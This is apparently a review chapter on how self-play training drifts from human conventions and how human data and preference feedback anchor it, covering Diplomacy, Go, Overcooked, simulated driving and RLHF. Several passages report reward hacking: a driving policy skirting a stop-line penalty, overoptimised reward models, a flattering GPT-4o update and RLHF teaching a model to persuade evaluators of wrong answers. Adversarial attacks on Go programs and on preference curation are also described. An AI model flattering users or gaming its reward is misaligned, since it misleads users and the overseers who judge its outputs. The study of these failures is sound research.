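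Among people who always shake hands, one of these programs scores 1 and the other scores 0. If half of all training runs produce each kind of program, the average score with people is 0.5, even though every run scored 1 in self-play. More training doesn't help, because the self-play score is already perfect. A match is even less likely when a task involves many conventions. A program that settles ten of them by chance, each with two options, matches people on all ten in about one run in a thousand.

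Skills learned through self-play carry over to human opponents in Go, because an optimal strategy in a two-player zero-sum game is safe against any opponent. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives language as the clearest case where such skills do not carry over. Programs that learned to communicate from scratch by talking to each other would almost certainly not end up speaking English.

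Even programs that start with English can drift away from it. In 2017 Mike Lewis and colleagues at Facebook trained agents on human negotiations over how to divide a set of objects, then let the agents negotiate with each other and learn from the results. When both agents kept learning, their messages diverged from human English, because the score depended on the deal, not the wording. The researchers dealt with this by letting only one agent keep learning.

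In 2019 Micah Carroll and colleagues found a similar gap in Overcooked, a game involving no language in which two cooks share a kitchen, put onions in a pot, and serve the soup. Agents trained by self-play did much better with copies of themselves than with people. Agents that had practised with a model of human play did better with people than the self-play agents did.

In *PopGen* (2026), a self-play agent failed to do the work its partner left undone. When it worked with an unfamiliar program that served soup but never fetched onions, the agent put no onions in the pot in any of 50 episodes, so there was nothing to serve. With a partner that only filled the pot, the agent fetched a dish about 22 times per episode but never scooped any soup. An agent trained with more varied partners put about five onions in the pot per episode when its partner fetched none.

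### Diplomacy and the penalty for leaving human play

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. Only one player can win outright, but players need each other's support to make progress. In the "no-press" version they can't talk, so they have to signal their intentions through their moves, relying on conventions for what those moves mean.

An earlier program, DORA, learned Diplomacy by self-play from a random start. It became superhuman at a two-player version, but in the full game it played poorly with anyone except copies of itself. Starting from a network trained on human games helped, but not enough, because the program still moved away from human play as self-play continued. Language models also start from human data, but that doesn't guarantee they will keep human conventions during self-play.

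Bakhtin and colleagues, mostly at Meta, therefore kept the human data in the objective throughout training. They first trained an anchor policy, $\tau_i$, to imitate moves from human games. (A policy gives the probability of each possible move.) Player $i$ then maximises

$$\tilde u_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) = u_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) - \lambda\, D_{KL}(\pi_i \,\|\, \tau_i)$$

where $\pi_i$ is the player's own policy, $\pi_{-i}$ stands for the other players' policies, $u_i$ is the expected reward, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. If the expected rewards $Q(a)$ of the moves are fixed, the best policy gives each move $a$ a probability proportional to

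$$\tau_i(a)\, e^{Q(a)/\lambda}$$

Suppose people choose move A 90% of the time and move B 10%, but B is worth 0.05 more on a scale from 0 to 1. The player chooses B about 15% of the time with $\lambda = 0.1$ and about 94% of the time with $\lambda = 0.01$. It can therefore improve on human play where the gain is large enough. But where two conventions are equally good, the rewards cancel out and the player follows the human proportions, so in the greeting game it would shake hands.

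People also differ in how carefully they look for the best move. The researchers' program, Diplodocus, models the other players with a range of $\lambda$ values but chooses its own moves with a low one, so it predicts fairly human behaviour from others and plays more strongly itself.

In a test, four programs played a total of 200 games against 62 people. Each game had one program and six people, who knew that a program was playing but not which player it was. An average player would score one-seventh, or about 14%.

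| Program | How it learned | Average score | Rank among 43 regular players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Self-play with the human penalty | 27% ± 4% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | The same, with a wider range of $\lambda$ | 26% ± 4% | 3 |
| BRBot | Practice against imitations of people | 23% ± 4% | 6 |
| DORA | Self-play from a random start | 13% ± 3% | 32 |

Three expert players also reviewed the games without knowing which program was which. All three picked a version of Diplodocus as the strongest program and as the one they would most like to cooperate with.

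The gap between Diplodocus and DORA is large, but the programs also planned their moves differently, so the penalty in training may not explain all of it. When Bakhtin and colleagues compared training methods using the same planning for each, those without the penalty still did far worse against human-like programs. The researchers acknowledge that the tournament can't show whether Diplodocus or BRBot is stronger, because the margins of error overlap. The tournament therefore gives good evidence that human data helps in this game, but weaker evidence that self-play improves much on practice against imitations of people.

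### How adversaries beat superhuman Go programs

Playing against copies of itself can mislead a program even in Go, which doesn't depend on human conventions. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained programs to defeat the self-play program KataGo. These programs won more than 97% of their games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

The adversaries don't play Go well, but they beat KataGo by steering it into positions where it makes serious blunders. In the best-known "cyclic" attack, KataGo's stones form a ring around some of the adversary's stones, and KataGo doesn't detect in time that the adversary is about to capture the whole ring. The same attack worked on other superhuman Go programs without further training of the adversary, and human experts learned to win with it without computer help.

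KataGo's 97% loss rate doesn't contradict the theorem about zero-sum games, because it means that KataGo was far from an equilibrium strategy. The rules correctly determined the winner of every practice game, but two copies with the same blind spot are unlikely to reach the positions that would expose it.

An obvious remedy is to add the missing positions to the training data. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this and two other defences:

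- training on positions that people had constructed to resemble the attack
- repeated rounds in which they trained a new adversary and then trained the Go program against it
- a different type of neural network

Some of these defences stopped the known attacks, but none withstood a newly trained adversary. Most of the reliable new attacks were variants of the cyclic attack, so the programs seem to have learned to handle particular examples without learning the general idea.

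KataGo, a Go program trained largely through self-play, can beat nearly everyone and still lose to a weak player who knows how to exploit a particular flaw. This happens even though Go should be an easy case for self-play, since researchers can generate unlimited games and the winner is always clear. Ordinary opponents are unlikely to find such a flaw by accident, so a program's average performance is a poor guide to how badly it could do against someone deliberately trying to fool it.

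### Practising in many kitchens

A program that practises only with copies of itself needs variety in its training. Researchers usually add it by training the program with a population of different partners. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, kept a single partner and varied the environment.

They began with a game much like the greeting example. Two agents start on opposite sides of a grid and must enter different goal squares. One can go up while the other goes down, or the reverse, and either way earns the full score. Agents trained by ordinary self-play failed with partners from separate training runs. Training with varied partners helped on the original grid, but those agents failed when the goals moved. The researchers then trained agents by self-play on grids with random starting points and goals. With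 unfamiliar partners on a grid they had never seen, these agents scored 0.931, compared with 0.955 for a perfect partner.

A plausible explanation is that a rule like "I go up and you go down" fails on grids where the goals are on the left and right. An agent that has to succeed on many grids does better with a rule that depends on the situation, such as watching where its partner is heading and taking the other goal. Such a rule is also more likely to work with an unfamiliar partner.

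Jha and colleagues then wrote a program that can generate about $10^{17}$ different solvable Overcooked kitchens, and tested the resulting agents with 80 people in two kitchens that the agents had not trained in. When paired with people, the new agents scored higher than agents trained by ordinary self-play or with a population of partners, but lower than agents trained with E3T, the best earlier method, which had practised in the test kitchens. People still rated the new agents as more adaptable and less frustrating than the E3T agents, and collided with them less often. The researchers suggest that the new agents scored lower than E3T partly because they tended to get out of people's way.

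This is direct evidence that self-play can produce skills that work with people, even with no human games in the training data. The test was fairly similar to the training, though. The generator took its wall layouts from five standard kitchens, including the two in the human study, and varied what went where. All the kitchens also had the same rules and goal.

Later work has tested other kinds of variety in training. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026), 40 participants played Overcooked with agents that had practised with diverse, imperfect partners. These agents scored higher and collided with people less than agents trained with the comparison methods. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) varies both the kitchens and the partners in training, and reports that its agents did better than those from earlier methods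 when playing with programs that imitate people.

Varying the simulated training environments can only remove conventions that fail in at least one of them. Driving on the left works in every simulated town as long as everyone does it, so a program could not learn which side people drive on in France, however many towns it trained in.

### Driving learned entirely in simulation

The strongest evidence for self-play outside games comes from driving. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes a project at Apple that trained a driving policy without any recordings of human driving. In their simulator, Gigaflow, one neural network controls all the road users, including trucks, cyclists and pedestrians, with up to 150 in each simulated world.

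Each road user has its own destination. It earns rewards for reaching its goal and keeping to its lane, and penalties for collisions, red-light and stop-sign violations, and harsh acceleration or braking. The simulator randomises the weight of each reward for each road user and hides these weights from the others. As a result, some drivers are cautious, others run red lights, and a few drive against traffic. Copies of one network can behave quite differently, so the policy has to cope with drivers it can't predict.

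A full run covered 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on one machine with eight graphics chips. At the quoted cost of less than $5 per million km, the run would cost under $8,000.

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested the policy on three public benchmarks without training on any of them, and report that it beat the best specialised system on each:

- **CARLA** uses long routes in a simulated city with scripted hazards. The policy scored 93 out of 100 on the standard test routes.
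- **nuPlan** uses short scenarios based on recorded driving. The policy had 15 collisions in 1,118 scenarios.
- **Waymax** uses scenarios from Waymo's recordings. The policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios, or 0.4%. The researchers judged that it had caused, and could have avoided, only five of them.

In both nuPlan and Waymax, a rule-based program called the Intelligent Driver Model controls the other vehicles, so the paper overstates the role of people when it describes these as tests among recorded human drivers. Waymax's vehicles follow the paths that people took, but the program decides when they speed up and slow down. The results show that the policy can handle unfamiliar maps and drivers other than copies of itself, but not how it would negotiate with a person.

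In a long simulation, the policy drove more than 3 million km on average between incidents, whereas American drivers average about 829,000 km per police-reported crash. This comparison also needs care, because every other road user in the simulation was a copy of the policy, set to prioritise safety. Similarly, two copies playing the greeting game can get a perfect score whether or not their conventions match anyone else's.

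### What the simulators took from the real world

Gigaflow used no human driving data, but its designers built many human conventions into it. They drew the lanes on its eight synthetic maps and gave each one a direction. Because the reward favors following the lane, the side of the road to drive on was fixed before training began. People also wrote the traffic rules in the reward and the physics of the vehicles. Other simulators take somewhat more from the real world. The one in *TerraTransfer* (2026), for example, uses the geometry of real roads but generates every destination.

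Cusumano-Towner and colleagues call their reward "minimalistic". But in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) count nine individually tuned terms in it and describe this kind of design as laborious and brittle. They also point out that an agent rewarded only for arriving safely may learn to drive in reverse or on the wrong side of the road. Eugene Vinitsky worked on both papers.

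*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) shows what can happen when the reward leaves out a convention. The researchers trained similar policies on a detailed map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to put one in a real car. Their reward had no term for giving way. They set up 63 encounters in which a car on a main road and a car on a side road would collide if neither slowed down. Each encounter had a line requiring the car on the side road to give way.

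The policy controlled both cars, and they never collided. But in 59% of the encounters, the car on the main road gave way to the one on the side road. When the researchers hid the line from the policy, its behaviour changed in only one encounter. The copies had learned to avoid each other largely without relying on the right-of-way rule. A person on the main road would expect the other car to stop, so the same behaviour could cause a crash.

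The policy also learned to get around a rule that the reward did include. The simulator penalised cars for crossing a red stop line, but the line covered only the lane entering the junction, so the policy sometimes drove around it through the oncoming lane. This accounted for about 16% of the 110 red-light violations the researchers inspected.

These policies were much weaker drivers than Gigaflow's, with networks about a tenth of the size. The better of the two scored only 30 on the CARLA routes where Gigaflow's scored 93, so Gigaflow's policy may not share their faults. But their failures do show that when a policy drives among copies of itself, a lack of collisions is poor evidence that it follows the rules.

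### Thirty minutes of human driving

Cornelisse and colleagues measured how much human data it takes to correct such habits. They gave agents a simple reward of +1 for reaching the destination and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. They also added a KL penalty for diverging from a policy that imitates human drivers, similar to the one used in Diplomacy. Their version reverses the order of the two policies in the divergence, so it penalises an agent most for ruling out actions that people take.

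They then placed each trained agent among replays of human traffic in 10,000 new scenarios. An "at-fault" collision is one that the agent caused.

| Training | Human driving data | At-fault collisions | Left the road | Completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play only | None | 2.1% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
| Self-play with the penalty | 10 minutes | 1.4% | 1.4% | 94.1% |
| Self-play with the penalty | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
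| Self-play with the penalty | 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.1% | 97.6% |
| Imitation of people | 52 days | 1.6% | 1.1% | 65.4% |

A penalty based on thirty minutes of human driving cut the agents' at-fault collisions by two-thirds. The remaining collisions were also less severe, with 2% above the 15 mph threshold for serious injury risk, compared with 23% without the penalty. Agents with the penalty kept longer distances and gave way more often, while those without it drove fast and swerved around other cars.

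But the share of trips completed safely hardly changed, because agents with the 30-minute penalty left the road more than twice as often. The human data made the agents safer for other people without making them better drivers overall. One would expect this if human data is mainly useful for learning conventions, which require far less data than the whole skill of driving.

*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* used 30 minutes of human driving, but it also took its roads, starting positions and destinations from Waymo's recordings. Its tests replay recorded human traffic, which can't react to the agent. A replayed driver won't brake when the agent pulls out or hesitate when it behaves strangely, so these tests can't fully measure coordination.

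It's also uncertain how much self-play itself contributes to driving skill. *DriveZero* (2026) compared a policy that learned alongside up to ten copies of itself with one that learned alone among recorded and rule-driven traffic. The two performed about equally well across six evaluations. Cornelisse and colleagues found more mixed results. Agents trained only against replays had fewer at-fault collisions with replays but more with copies of themselves.

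### From simulation to the road

All three main driving studies took place entirely in simulation. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues write that nobody can claim such policies work in the physical world until researchers have transferred them there. Sisask and colleagues consider the collision rates in their study too high for real traffic, and Cornelisse and colleagues leave the question of real-world transfer open. *Sim2Real-AD* (2026) describes the real-world use of driving policies trained in simulation as still limited.

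A real car must also detect nearby vehicles with sensors that make errors and can't see through a parked lorry, whereas the policies from Tartu receive the vehicles' exact positions and speeds. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) addresses part of this problem by training policies on images that a simulator renders from the driver's viewpoint. Rain, glare or dirt on the lens can still make real images differ from the simulated ones.

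## Human-preference data as an anchor

Programs can check some behaviour, such as whether a simulated car ran a red light, but they can't reliably judge whether a condolence letter is tactful. For tasks like this, developers show people two outputs and ask which is better. These choices are real data even if a model wrote both outputs, so they can anchor training on otherwise synthetic text to what people prefer, though people don't always prefer what is true or good for them.

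### From choices to a reward model

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes it, developers fine-tune a language model on good examples, then ask people to compare its responses to the same prompt. The developers train a reward model to predict those choices, and train the language model to score well on it. They need the reward model because training produces far more responses than people could read.

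The reward model gives each response $y$ a number $r(y)$. The Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians have used since 1952, converts two such numbers into the probability that a person prefers the first response:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{e^{r(y_1)}}{e^{r(y_1)} + e^{r(y_2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(y_1)-r(y_2))}}$$

If two responses have equal rewards, the reward model predicts that people will choose each one half the time. With a gap of 0.69, it predicts that people will choose the higher-reward response 67% of the time, and with a gap of 2, 88% of the time. Training adjusts the reward model to lower $-\log P$ for the response that the person chose. Pre-training uses the same loss, but to predict the next word instead of a person's choice.

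The formula depends only on the difference between rewards. Adding 5 to every reward wouldn't change any prediction, so the data can't show whether the better of two responses is any good. The formula also can't distinguish disagreement from indifference. If 60% of people choose a formal letter and 40% a casual one, the reward gap is $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41, whether everyone is nearly indifferent or two groups hold strong and opposite views.

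### What the KL penalty holds in place

Developers rarely train for reward alone. They look for the policy $\pi$, the model's distribution over responses, that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\, D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy is

$$\pi^{*}(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

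This follows from solving the formula for $r(y)$ and substituting the result into the objective, which becomes $\beta\log Z - \beta D_{KL}(\pi\|\pi^{*})$. The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the second reaches its maximum, zero, only when $\pi = \pi^{*}$. The Diplomacy program that had to stay close to human play used the same form, with moves in place of responses.

The exponential factor ties the model to people's judgments, as far as the reward model has captured them, while the reference factor ties it to the text that the reference model learned from, including grammar, facts and ordinary ways of writing. If the reference model gives a response zero probability, the trained model can't produce it, however high the reward.

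The reference gives only limited protection against very unlikely responses. Suppose it gives a bizarre response a probability of one in a million, and all other responses have equal rewards. The bizarre response becomes as likely as all the others combined if its reward is higher by $\beta\ln(10^6)$, or $13.8\beta$. With $\beta = 0.1$, that gap is 1.38. To produce it, the reward model would only have to predict, wrongly, that people would choose the bizarre response over an ordinary one 80% of the time.

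The reference must also stay fixed for the penalty to keep the model near its starting point. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a running average of the model's recent parameters as the reference. This limits how quickly the model changes, but not how far it can eventually move.

### Retraining on the outputs people select

People's choices can also shape a model without a reward model. The image generator Midjourney gives users four pictures for each prompt, and they choose one to enlarge. The public dataset JourneyDB collects the enlarged pictures. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyzes what happens if each new model trains on what people selected from the previous model's outputs.

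In their theory, a person sees $K$ outputs and picks one by the Bradley-Terry rule, extended to more than two options. When $K$ is very large, the next model gives output $x$ the probability

$$p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x)\,\frac{e^{r(x)}}{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_t}\left[e^{r(y)}\right]}$$

Each round therefore multiplies an output's probability by the exponential of its reward, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Suppose there are only two outputs, equally likely at first, and this exponential is twice as large for the better one. The odds in favor of the better output are then 2 to 1 after one round, 4 to 1 after two and 8 to 1 after three. The table shows the better output's share under this rule and three variations. In the last two rows, both outputs are equally common in the real data.

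| Training data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected from a very large set | 67% | 80% | 89% | 99.9% |
| Selected from two outputs | 58% | 66% | 74% | 98% |
| Large set, 10% real data | 65% | 76% | 83% | 90% |
| Large set, 50% real data | 58% | 62% | 63% | 64% |

Without real data, the model satisfies people more with each round and eventually produces only what they like best. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of $e^{r}$ rises by at least an amount proportional to its variance, so the improvement comes from differences in reward among the outputs and gradually removes them. But outputs that share the highest reward keep their relative proportions. If people liked pictures of cats and dogs equally and preferred both to everything else, both would survive, at least if each model learned its data perfectly.

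After $t$ rounds, an output's probability is proportional to $p_0(x)\,e^{t\,r(x)}$, where $p_0$ is the first model. This is the solution to KL-penalised RLHF with $\beta = 1/t$, so ten rounds of selection have the same effect as RLHF with $\beta = 0.1$, and a hundred rounds have the same effect as $\beta = 0.01$. Repeated selection therefore amounts to RLHF with a KL penalty that automatically weakens with each round.

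Real data stops this process because it brings back outputs that people didn't choose. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the model stays within a fixed KL divergence of the real data if the ratio of synthetic to real data is below $1/(K-1)$. More than half of the data must therefore be real when people choose between two outputs, and more than three-quarters when they choose among four. The proof requires these proportions, but judging by the table, much less real data appears to be enough to prevent total collapse.

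Their experiments used an image generator and CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes. A classifier stood in for the people. When the classifier favoured aeroplanes, the generator collapsed to aeroplanes over ten rounds. The researchers then rewarded the classifier's confidence in whatever class it detected, which should favour clear pictures of any subject. Some classes still became increasingly more common than others, because the classifier recognised them more easily. When two-thirds of the training data was real, the classes stayed about equally common, and the average reward still rose before levelling off.

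### Groups that disagree, tastes that change and votes that mislead

The theory so far assumes that everyone has the same taste. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) studies selection that switches at random between two kinds of preference, with the first used for a share $q$ of the selections. If the outputs that score highest under each preference are clearly separate and score low under the other, the model settles on a mixture of the two groups in proportions close to $q$ and $1-q$, without any real data.

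This protects a minority only if its preference is strong. Suppose people who never choose casual letters make 70% of the selections, and people who lean towards casual letters make the other 30%. In the large-choice version of the theory, casual letters survive only if the second group's $e^{r}$ is more than $1/0.3 \approx 3.3$ times as high for casual letters as for formal ones. This is equivalent to the group choosing the casual letter more than about 77% of the time in a direct comparison. If the preference is weaker, casual letters die out even though the people making 30% of the selections prefer them. If a developer pools all the choices into one reward model, even a strong minority preference is not protected, because the pooled model always scores formal letters higher.

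People's tastes may also shift towards what a model shows them. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, cite experiments in which biased writing assistants changed their users' opinions. In their simulation, users' preferences move 1% of the way towards the model's average output each round. When users initially favoured aeroplanes, the share of aeroplanes rose from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds, but the model moved towards cats when users initially favoured those.

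Fixed preferences produced the same kind of collapse, so this doesn't show that changing tastes make the outcome much worse. But changing tastes do weaken the anchor. In Li and colleagues' information-theoretic argument, the outside signal must stay independent of the model being trained, and a person whose taste follows the model is no longer fully independent of it.

With 90% real data, the classes stayed nearly equal regardless of the users' initial preferences. Wei and colleagues also prove that enough real data leads to a single stable outcome, but with the settings they used, the proof applies only if the synthetic share is below one part in ten billion. They describe the proof's constants as worst-case values, so the experiment is the better guide here.

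The choice of real data also matters. Wei and colleagues wanted four of the ten classes to keep at least 8% of the output each. All four fell short when half of the training data was real and the real half was spread evenly over the classes, but they stayed above 8% when only a third was real and the real third was chosen to favour them.

Some selectors may want to do harm, such as people paid by a rival company to choose bad outputs. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (Wei and Zhang, 2025) simulated this by reversing 20% of the choices between pairs of CIFAR-10 images. Random reversals gave results that varied between runs, but the generator still produced a fair number of images from the users' favourite classes. When an algorithm picked the reversals that would do the most damage, the generator ended up producing mostly images from the classes that users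 liked least.

The pictures didn't get noticeably worse, so a check on image quality would have missed the attack. Adding real data didn't defeat the attack. It pulled the generator back towards the real data's mix of classes, but not towards what users wanted, because unselected real images contain no information about users' preferences. The attack assumed that the rival knew those preferences well and could control a known share of the choices, which may be hard in practice.

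Companies' models also learn from each other's outputs. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (2026) studies this case. Wei and colleagues summarise its conclusion as a warning that even well-meant selection can have the opposite of its intended effect.

### When the reward rises and quality falls

Even honest, stable preferences are a weak anchor if the reward model predicts them badly. To measure how much this matters, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton at OpenAI used a large reward model in place of people in 2022 and called its scores the "gold" reward. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, then optimised a language model against the smaller ones.

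The smaller model's score kept rising, while the gold reward rose and then fell. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold reward followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The first curve applies to picking the best of $n$ responses, and the second to reinforcement learning. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted separately for each method, and this $\beta$ is not the penalty strength. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, for example, the first curve peaks at $d = 2.5$ and returns to zero at $d = 5$. A developer who watched only the smaller model's score would see steady progress throughout.

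Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better results. A KL penalty didn't raise the gold reward the language model reached at a given KL distance from its starting point, and its effect was much like stopping training early. Because another model judged the comparisons in place of human raters, the experiment measured the errors in copying a judge but not the judge's own errors.

In 2024 Rafael Rafailov and colleagues found the same pattern in methods that train a language model directly on preference data, without a separate reward model. Asghari and colleagues write that earlier algorithms for continuous RLHF also "tank" after some number of batches. Lowering the learning rate only delayed the drop, and it reduced performance. They prevented the drop by adding a small positive constant to every training signal. As in Gao's experiment, a larger reward model scored the results; theirs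 was built on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro.

### What people prefer and what is true

OpenAI saw the effect in ChatGPT, which hundreds of millions of people used. On 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. The new version flattered users, agreed with their doubts and encouraged their anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

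In an account published that May, OpenAI wrote that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. Its standard tests looked good, and the users who tried the update in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured flattery. This is the company's own explanation, and outsiders can't check how much each change contributed.

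The trial measured whether users liked the answers in the moment, which the new reward also encouraged, so it couldn't reveal the problem. A person who asks whether to stop taking a medicine may give a thumbs-up to an answer that agrees with him and find out only weeks later that it was bad advice. Silver and Sutton object to preference data for this reason.

Training can also make a small error in people's judgment much larger. Suppose a wrong answer sounds so confident that 60% of people prefer it to the correct one. The reward model then scores it 0.41 higher. If the reference model gives both answers the same probability and $\beta = 0.1$, training multiplies the odds of the wrong answer by $e^{4.05}$, or about 58, and its share rises from 50% to 98%. Collecting more human comparisons wouldn't help, because that would only measure the 60% more precisely.

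In 2024, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues gave people a few minutes to judge each of a language model's answers. RLHF made the model better at convincing them that its answers were right, but no better at the tasks. After RLHF, people accepted incorrect answers 24% more often on reading questions and 18% more often on programming problems. They would presumably have made fewer mistakes with more time or with tools for checking the answers.

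### Replacing some of the human judgments

*Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) calls the collection of human choices "a critical bottleneck", and developers have looked for ways to use fewer of them. In 2022 Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI, in which people write a list of principles and a model applies them. The model first criticises and revises its own responses using the principles, and trains on the revisions. It then compares pairs of responses by the same principles, and those comparisons train a reward model. Bai and colleagues used this method for harmlessness but still relied on human choices for helpfulness.

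A few pages of principles, which anyone can read and criticise, can replace many thousands of separate human judgments. The principles still come from people, but a model now decides how they apply to each case. "Deep Reinforcement Learning" notes that a model's judgments scale well but may carry over the model's biases.

In 2024, Weizhe Yuan and colleagues introduced self-rewarding language models, which score their own responses against a written rubric during training. The model trains on its highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt, then repeats the process. Over three rounds, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from about 10% to 20%, according to an automatic judge. The average length of its answers more than doubled, so part of that gain may come from the judge favoring longer answers. Unlike a majority-vote reward, which measures only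 whether the model agrees with itself, a rubric provides a separate standard, but the model still has to apply it correctly.

In the Meta study *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025) also removed the human prompts. A single three-billion-parameter Llama model writes prompts as the proposer and responds to them as the solver. A separate reward model scores the responses. If $V(q)$ is the average score of the solver's responses to prompt $q$, the proposer's reward is $-V(q)$, so its reward is highest for the prompts with the lowest average scores.

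That reward doesn't require a prompt to have a good answer. After 1,000 iterations, the proposer generated a request for a submarine that could dive to 100 metres on the air in one 12-litre scuba tank. A KL penalty discouraged meaningless text, but some runs still degenerated. With one reward model, the solver learned to answer most prompts in Python code, whether or not that was helpful.

Kuba and colleagues therefore added a second score, assigned by a frozen copy of the original model using a seven-point rubric. The rubric awards points for a clear prompt and for a response that is understandable, complete, well organised and likely to please the user, but none for whether the response is true. The solver's published answer to the submarine prompt gives the pressure at 100 metres as about 1,000 times that at sea level, but it is actually about 11 times.

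They compared the results with ordinary reinforcement learning on an existing set of prompts. GPT-4o judged each model's responses against the original model's on the AlpacaEval benchmark. The original model would win a third of the time against itself, because ties count separately.

| Training | Win rate, starting from the original model | Win rate, starting from the model trained on existing prompts |
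|---|---|---|
| Existing prompts | 40.9% | – |
| Self-play without the rubric | 40.1% | 40.0% |
| Self-play with the rubric | 40.6% | 43.1% |

Self-written prompts therefore worked about as well as existing ones, and self-play with the rubric added a little more when used as a second stage. Most of that extra gain was on one set of conversational questions, where the win rate rose from 28.7% to 46.3%. Performance fell on another set, of typical chatbot requests, and Kuba and colleagues suggest that the proposer's orderly style of prompt caused the drop.

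The method is "data-free" only in the sense that it needs no prompts. The scores came from Skywork-Reward-V2, a reward model trained on preference data. When Kuba and colleagues used an older reward model, rewards went up but no method's benchmark scores did. They acknowledge that, without a way to verify answers, the quality of the reward model limits how good the solver can become.

### How much fresh feedback a model needs

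A reward model learns from people's choices among the responses that existed at the time. As the language model changes, it writes kinds of responses that were not in the reward model's training data, and the scores become less reliable. Developers therefore repeat the process. In each round, people compare responses from the current model, the developers retrain the reward model on those comparisons, and the language model trains against the new version. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) reports that the developers of Claude and Llama have used this approach.

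Asghari and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, tested a way to reach the same performance with fewer preference choices. Their baseline collected all its choices on responses from the original nine-billion-parameter model. Their method updated both the language model and the reward model after every 64 choices, and asked about pairs of responses for which the reward was uncertain. With fewer than 20,000 choices, it matched the baseline's performance with 200,000. They expect a million choices with their method to match a billion with the baseline, but that estimate extrapolates far beyond their data.

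The Gemini-based reward model made the choices in place of people. It responds instantly and consistently, so the reduction in comparisons needed could be smaller with real people. The result still suggests that recent, well-chosen comparisons are much more useful than a large stock of old ones.

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind the chat characters in Meta's apps, developed between January 2024 and September 2025. For each new version, the team collected recent conversations, had annotators compare responses and trained new reward models.

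Meta also rebuilt one of its training sets with each update, using responses to recent user messages. It chose these responses with the help of the reward models and tried to keep them as close as possible to what the current model writes. Meta chose how often to renew its data, so the schedule doesn't show how quickly an old reward model would have become unreliable.

With this constant renewal, seven of the eight versions Meta tested after the public launch increased use of the characters. Nie and colleagues treated annotators' choices as the main reward and users' behaviour as a noisier addition. They filtered out pairs of responses that differed too much in length or number of emojis, so that the reward model wouldn't learn to favour those features. But their goal was engagement, which a model can increase without being truthful.

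Fresh feedback also gives the language model some influence over the reward model that scores it. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (2026) analyses this as a game in which the language model's responses determine what the reward model learns next, and the reward model's scores determine how the language model changes. For example, if the language model stops writing blunt answers, raters can no longer choose them, and the next reward model learns nothing new about how much people value bluntness. The paper proposes a penalty based on how strongly the language model's responses would shift the reward model when it is retrained. Developers could also add responses from people or unrelated models to each round of comparisons, so that raters can still choose the kinds of answer the current model has stopped giving.
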